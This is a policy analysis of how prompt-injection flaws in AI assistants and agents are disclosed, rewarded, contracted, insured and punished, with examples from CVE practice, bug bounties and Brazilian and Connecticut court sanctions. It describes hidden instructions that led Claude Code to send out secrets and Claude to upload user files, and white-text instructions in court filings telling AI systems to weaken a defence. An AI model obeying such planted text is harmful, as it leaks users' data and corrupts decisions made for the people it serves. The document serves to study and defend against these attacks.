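Security teams track software flaws by CVE number, such as the one EchoLeak received. A customer can look up the number, check whether it runs the affected version and install the fix. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the lack of such identifiers for AI-specific problems makes them slower to fix once they are discovered.

The CVE programme is voluntary and authorises vendors, researchers and others to issue CVE numbers. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor usually gets the first chance to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses a number or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide instead. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. The finder therefore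 has more leverage after publishing the flaw. If a vendor doesn't issue its own numbers and won't request one, the finder can request one from MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the programme.

Hidden-instruction flaws fit this system badly. A record has to name a product and should identify the fixed version, but the general weakness affects every language model and has no fixed version. The rules also advise against assigning a number to a method of evading "inherently imperfect" detection, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new wording that gets past a prompt-injection filter would therefore not normally get a number. Copilot's filter overlooked a link format, which is an ordinary software mistake and would get one.

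Two other rules bear on the disputes over Anthropic's products. Under the first, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes by an authorised user should not. This helps Anthropic in the calendar dispute because the user had installed the command tool, though it helps less if the danger of combining the tools was poorly documented. Under the second, if developers can use a shared component such as the MCP kits securely, each vulnerable product gets its own number; otherwise, the component gets a single one. GitHub's installation withstood OX's tests, which suggests that each product should get its own number and that application developers should make the repairs.

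The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when prompt injection should get a CVE number. Its drafters thought most problems arose in applications, not in models. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a catalogue of types of flaw, already has an entry for prompt injection. Issuers may not refuse a number merely because the product uses AI, and should lean towards issuing one when they cannot decide. However, *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that coordination is still hard when one flaw affects several AI systems.

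The American agency CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They could soon assign CVE numbers to other companies' flaws while keeping the first right to decide whether their own flaws get one.

### One public fix, one silent fix

In 2025, Rehberger found that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Code read secrets and send them out inside requests for internet addresses. The attack used network commands that Claude Code ran without asking for permission. Anthropic removed those commands from the pre-approved list, and the flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2025-55284. Customers could find out what had happened and check that they had the fixed version.

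Microsoft handled a flaw in Copilot's audit log differently. In July 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log might not show that Copilot had opened the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August but told him it would neither issue a CVE number nor notify customers. It had rated the flaw "important", and it issued CVE numbers for flaws in its cloud services only when it rated them "critical". The flaw did not involve hidden instructions, but investigators would rely on that log after an attack that did. Customers whose logs from earlier months were incomplete learned of the problem from Korman.

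The CVE rules can be read to allow this. They recommend a public number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when somebody other than the vendor has to act. A vendor that repairs its own servers can argue that nobody else needs to act, but customers need to know whether somebody took their data before the repair.

Google refused to make the change FireTail wanted, Anthropic refused LayerX, and publicity did not lead either company to act as the researchers had hoped. Disclosure has therefore changed what vendors do mainly when they already agreed that they had a bug.

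### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws privately. The vendor decides which flaws qualify, so its rules show which attacks it accepts as its problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Prompt injection was in scope less often (71%) than model extraction (90%), the copying of a model by querying it. Neither figure can be a share of all 264 vendors, because only 64% had a channel.

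The four largest vendors accept some hidden-instruction attacks. They revise their programmes often, so the table gives the date of each rule.

| Vendor | Accepts | Excludes | Rule dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent and causes harm or leaks data, if it works at least half the time | Ordinary jailbreaks | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Theft of a user's data through its products | Jailbreaks and harmful content, which go to separate programmes | October 2025, when it clarified the scope |
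| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, for up to $20,000 before bonuses | Jailbreaks and problems with what the model writes | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Planted text that steals another user's data or acts for that user, for up to $30,000 | Attacks that affect only the attacker's own session | 2025 |

All four pay only if an attack has a harmful consequence, not merely because somebody fooled the model. This is sensible, since they would otherwise keep paying for the same known weakness. But it excludes attacks that only produce a false answer, such as the wrong organiser in Gemini's calendar.

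OpenAI's threshold also leaves out attacks that work one time in ten, which criminals can still use by sending more emails. The threshold does save OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce.

Vendors can also misread their own rules. In October 2025 Rehberger reported that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within about an hour. Days later it said such data theft was in scope and its process had gone wrong. The same route later worked against Cowork, Anthropic's next product, even though Anthropic had accepted the report.

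Bounties have changed vendors' conduct, since vendors have repaired flaws reported through them. The payments are too small to matter to companies of this size. Vendors make the repairs because they know the finder will probably publish the flaw.

### What the contracts promise

The 2025 versions of the vendors' standard American terms make it difficult for a customer who loses money to recover it under the contract.

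| Vendor | Most a consumer can recover | Usual limit for a business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is more | 12 months' fees |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more | 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 for a free service | 12 months' fees |

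The liability limits have exceptions, and European consumer law overrides some of the limits. The business terms also exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. None of the four vendors promises in its standard terms that its model will resist hidden instructions. They do make security commitments when they process personal data for a business, and the business could try to enforce those commitments after a leak.

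Suppose the 40-person estate agency pays €30 a month per employee for the assistant, or €14,400 a year. If its contract has the usual limit and the agency has to compensate the buyer who lost €30,000, it could recover less than half of that from the software firm, even if it proved that the firm was entirely at fault. The firm's contract with the model provider similarly limits what the firm can recover.

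Vendors offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs and damages, but mainly for claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property. Competition can spread these promises quickly. In 2023, business customers worried that AI output would get them sued, and Microsoft offered protection in September, Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. No vendor is known to have offered a similar general promise for hidden instructions.

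One reason may be that a vendor can usually defend a copyright claim in a single lawsuit on behalf of all its customers, while losses from a hijacked agent depend on what each customer connected to it. A vendor could cover only customers who kept the recommended settings on, much as the copyright indemnities depend on customers using the product as instructed.

Vendors instead warn users about the risks. In its October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft said that the product was "for entertainment purposes only" and that people used it at their own risk. A month later, its support page for experimental agents in Windows warned that planted text could lead an agent to steal data or install malware, and advised people to switch the feature on only if they understood the security implications. The Copilot wording mostly protects Microsoft, but the Windows warning gives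 careful users a real choice because it is specific and the feature was off by default.

Large customers can often negotiate a separate, higher liability limit for data breaches when they buy business software, commonly several times the annual fee, along with rights to prompt notice and to see security test results. But the higher limit usually applies only when the vendor has broken its security obligations. If an agent used access that the customer had granted, the vendor may deny breaking them, so a buyer worried about hidden instructions should name them in the clause. Contracts have so far shifted losses between companies, and there is little sign that they have made the standard product safer for anyone else.

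### Insurers and government buyers

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes a business's general liability cover for injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for other policies, including the professional liability cover that a software firm would rely on if a customer sued.

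These exclusions often make little difference for leaks, because many general liability policies already exclude data breaches. Businesses usually insure against breaches with a cyber policy, and some cyber insurers are including AI risks rather than excluding them. Coalition added wording in 2024 to make clear that it covers security failures involving AI. Coverage for stolen payments is less certain. A policy may cover a transfer that a criminal tricked an employee into making, but leave unclear whether it also covers one that the employee's AI agent was tricked into making.

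An insurance exclusion leaves the customer with the loss and gives the vendor no reason to act unless customers complain. Lower premiums for products that pass good tests would give vendors a stronger reason. The closest example is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance for agents with an audit that includes adversarial testing. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs has gone through the audit, so insurance has influenced at least one vendor, but there is no sign of a similar effect on the four large ones.

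Governments buy enough software to set conditions for vendors. *FLARE-AI* notes that American civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have vulnerability disclosure policies. These policies give researchers somewhere to send a report, but a contractor can comply and still reply "no action". The White House's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, covers matters such as the government's data, testing and dependence on one supplier. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put the requirements into contracts. Neither the memorandum nor the statute limits how often a hidden instruction may succeed. A purchasing rule that set such a limit would affect vendors faster than a general law, because they could not sell to the government without meeting it.

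### Two lawyers in Brazil and a litigant in Connecticut

Courts have punished people for planting hidden instructions. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* describes in detail the first public case in Brazil, which ended on 12 May 2026 in a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. Two lawyers had filed an ordinary employment claim worth about R$842,500. In white text on a white background, they had included an instruction for any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents.

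That wording would have been most useful against the employer's lawyer, who might have asked an AI system to draft a defence, but the employer never responded to the claim. The court used Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts had built themselves. According to the court system's statement in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden text, kept it from being processed and alerted the judge, who examined it himself before deciding anything. Sagin, however, credits the judge with the discovery and doubts that most Brazilian courts' systems filter such text automatically.

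The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, out of a maximum of 20%. The fine was about R$84,250, or $16,000 according to Tom's Hardware. Brazilian procedure normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, to protect their independence, but he held that this protection does not cover sabotaging the court. He did not punish the client, who had no part in drafting the document and won part of the claim. The lawyers committed the offence by filing the text, whether or not any AI system obeyed it.

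The Connecticut litigant, Matthew Elliott, represented himself in a suit against the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. After a clerk refused his request for a default ruling against the group, he filed a motion on 24 July 2026 that included instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with him and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. Unusual white space revealed the hidden text. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the court does not use AI to process filings.

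Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott's next filing also contained hidden text, this time nonsense, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a hidden greeting and video link, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems, had copied part of the text into a second document by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke.

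Spader did not believe him. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Connecticut's new court rule on AI required people to check an AI system's output but did not cover tampering with its input, so Spader relied on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side cannot answer, and cited the Brazilian ruling, which he translated with Google's Gemini.

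He chose a narrow penalty. Elliott may continue his case and use AI to prepare his documents, but he has to file on paper. Paper filing is also a technical safeguard, because white text disappears when printed.

### Why punishment works in court and not on strangers

A court filing has a named author, and the court keeps the file and can punish whoever signed it. Anyone considering planting hidden instructions has to weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If courts caught one such filing in four, lawyers facing an R$84,250 fine would lose about R$21,000 per filing on average, and they would also risk their careers. A criminal using a disposable email account might face a one-in-100,000 chance of conviction for each message. Even a penalty as bad as losing $1 million would then have an expected cost of $10 per message, and a successful attack could bring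 in thousands.

The Brazilian fine did not end the practice even among lawyers. In June the bar in Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for it (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026), and an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on another (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). A court in Bahia sanctioned a third after Galileu found hidden text (OECD, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, 2026). On 1 October the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). These cases don't prove that deterrence failed, because some of the documents may predate the May ruling and courts had started looking harder for hidden instructions.

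Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) did not rely on punishment alone. Its technical note described the risk as inherent in models that process documents from outsiders (CNJ, 2026). Fining people who hide instructions gives a vendor no reason to change its product. The institution that protected Galileu had built the tool, used it and would have been embarrassed by a manipulated ruling. Commercial vendors seldom bear the loss so directly.

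### Reporting, defaults and strict liability

New rules could give vendors the reason to act that they now lack. The case for mandatory incident reporting is that people can't judge the risk of attacks when the companies that know about them don't disclose them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires reports of exploited flaws in the products it covers, but many hosted assistants fall outside it.

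Critics can point to the strain on the existing system. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted an average of 174 new CVE numbers a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year. Participants at a July forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026) described duplicates, false positives and invented findings from AI tools, and said much of the work falls on volunteers who maintain free software. A duty to report every suspicious email would make this worse, but one limited to attacks that caused an agent to leak data, spend money or run code would produce far fewer reports, and the vendor would already be investigating most of those attacks.

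Minimum defaults would require every product to ship with certain protections turned on. These could include removing invisible characters, blocking images from unapproved sites, and asking the user before text from an outsider triggers a command or a payment. Security engineers know how to build all of these, and defaults help customers who never open the settings page. The objection is that a fixed list becomes outdated. A rule written in 2024 might have required users to confirm every action, and they would have clicked through the prompts. A rule that specified results instead of particular protections would avoid this problem.

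Small developers can fairly object to the cost of an independent test, because they have few customers to spread it across. But the suppliers of models and software kits could build in most of the defaults once, and small firms would get them with the kit. A rule could also exempt hobbyists and volunteers, as the Cyber Resilience Act largely does.

Strict liability would make the vendor pay for harm even when it had been careful. The economist Steven Shavell made the main argument for it in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence rule makes companies take care, but companies that do so can ignore the remaining harm and expand as much as they like. A strictly liable company also has to consider whether the activity is worth its risk. A vendor of AI agents would therefore have to weigh the risk of promoting access to mailboxes and bank accounts, a decision courts rarely examine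 when judging whether a filter was good enough.

One objection to strict liability is moral hazard, because it would in effect insure customers, who might then connect too much to their AI systems. Another, which Shavell analysed later, is that a company with £200,000 in assets has little more to fear from a £2 million claim than from a £200,000 one. If insurers exclude AI losses, strict liability could bankrupt a small software firm without compensating the victim. It would work better against large vendors, for losses that occur while the customer has kept the recommended settings.

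All three rules might slow releases. If testing delays a release by a month, customers wait longer for a useful product and sometimes for better protection. But a vendor can release a security repair without also giving an agent a new power to spend money. Rules that let repairs through immediately and require tests only when an agent gains new abilities would avoid most of this delay. On the present evidence, narrow reporting and result-based defaults are easier to justify than general strict liability, because they impose little burden and apply where publicity and contracts have had the least effect.

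### Evidence that the market is enough

People who oppose new duties could win the argument with evidence of this kind:

- Vendors repair privately reported flaws as fast as those that reach the newspapers, and tell customers about both.
- Every leading vendor publishes results from the same demanding test, and delays a release that does worse than its predecessor.
- One vendor offers ordinary customers compensation for hidden-instruction losses, and its rivals match the offer within months, as they did for copyright.
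- Insurers charge less for products that withstand skilled attackers, and vendors improve their products to get the lower price.
- Successful attacks become rarer for each million tasks that agents carry out, while agents gain more access.

The last of these would be the most convincing because it measures harm to customers. It is also the hardest to obtain without a reporting rule, because vendors and deployers hold the records of successful attacks and most have no duty to publish them.
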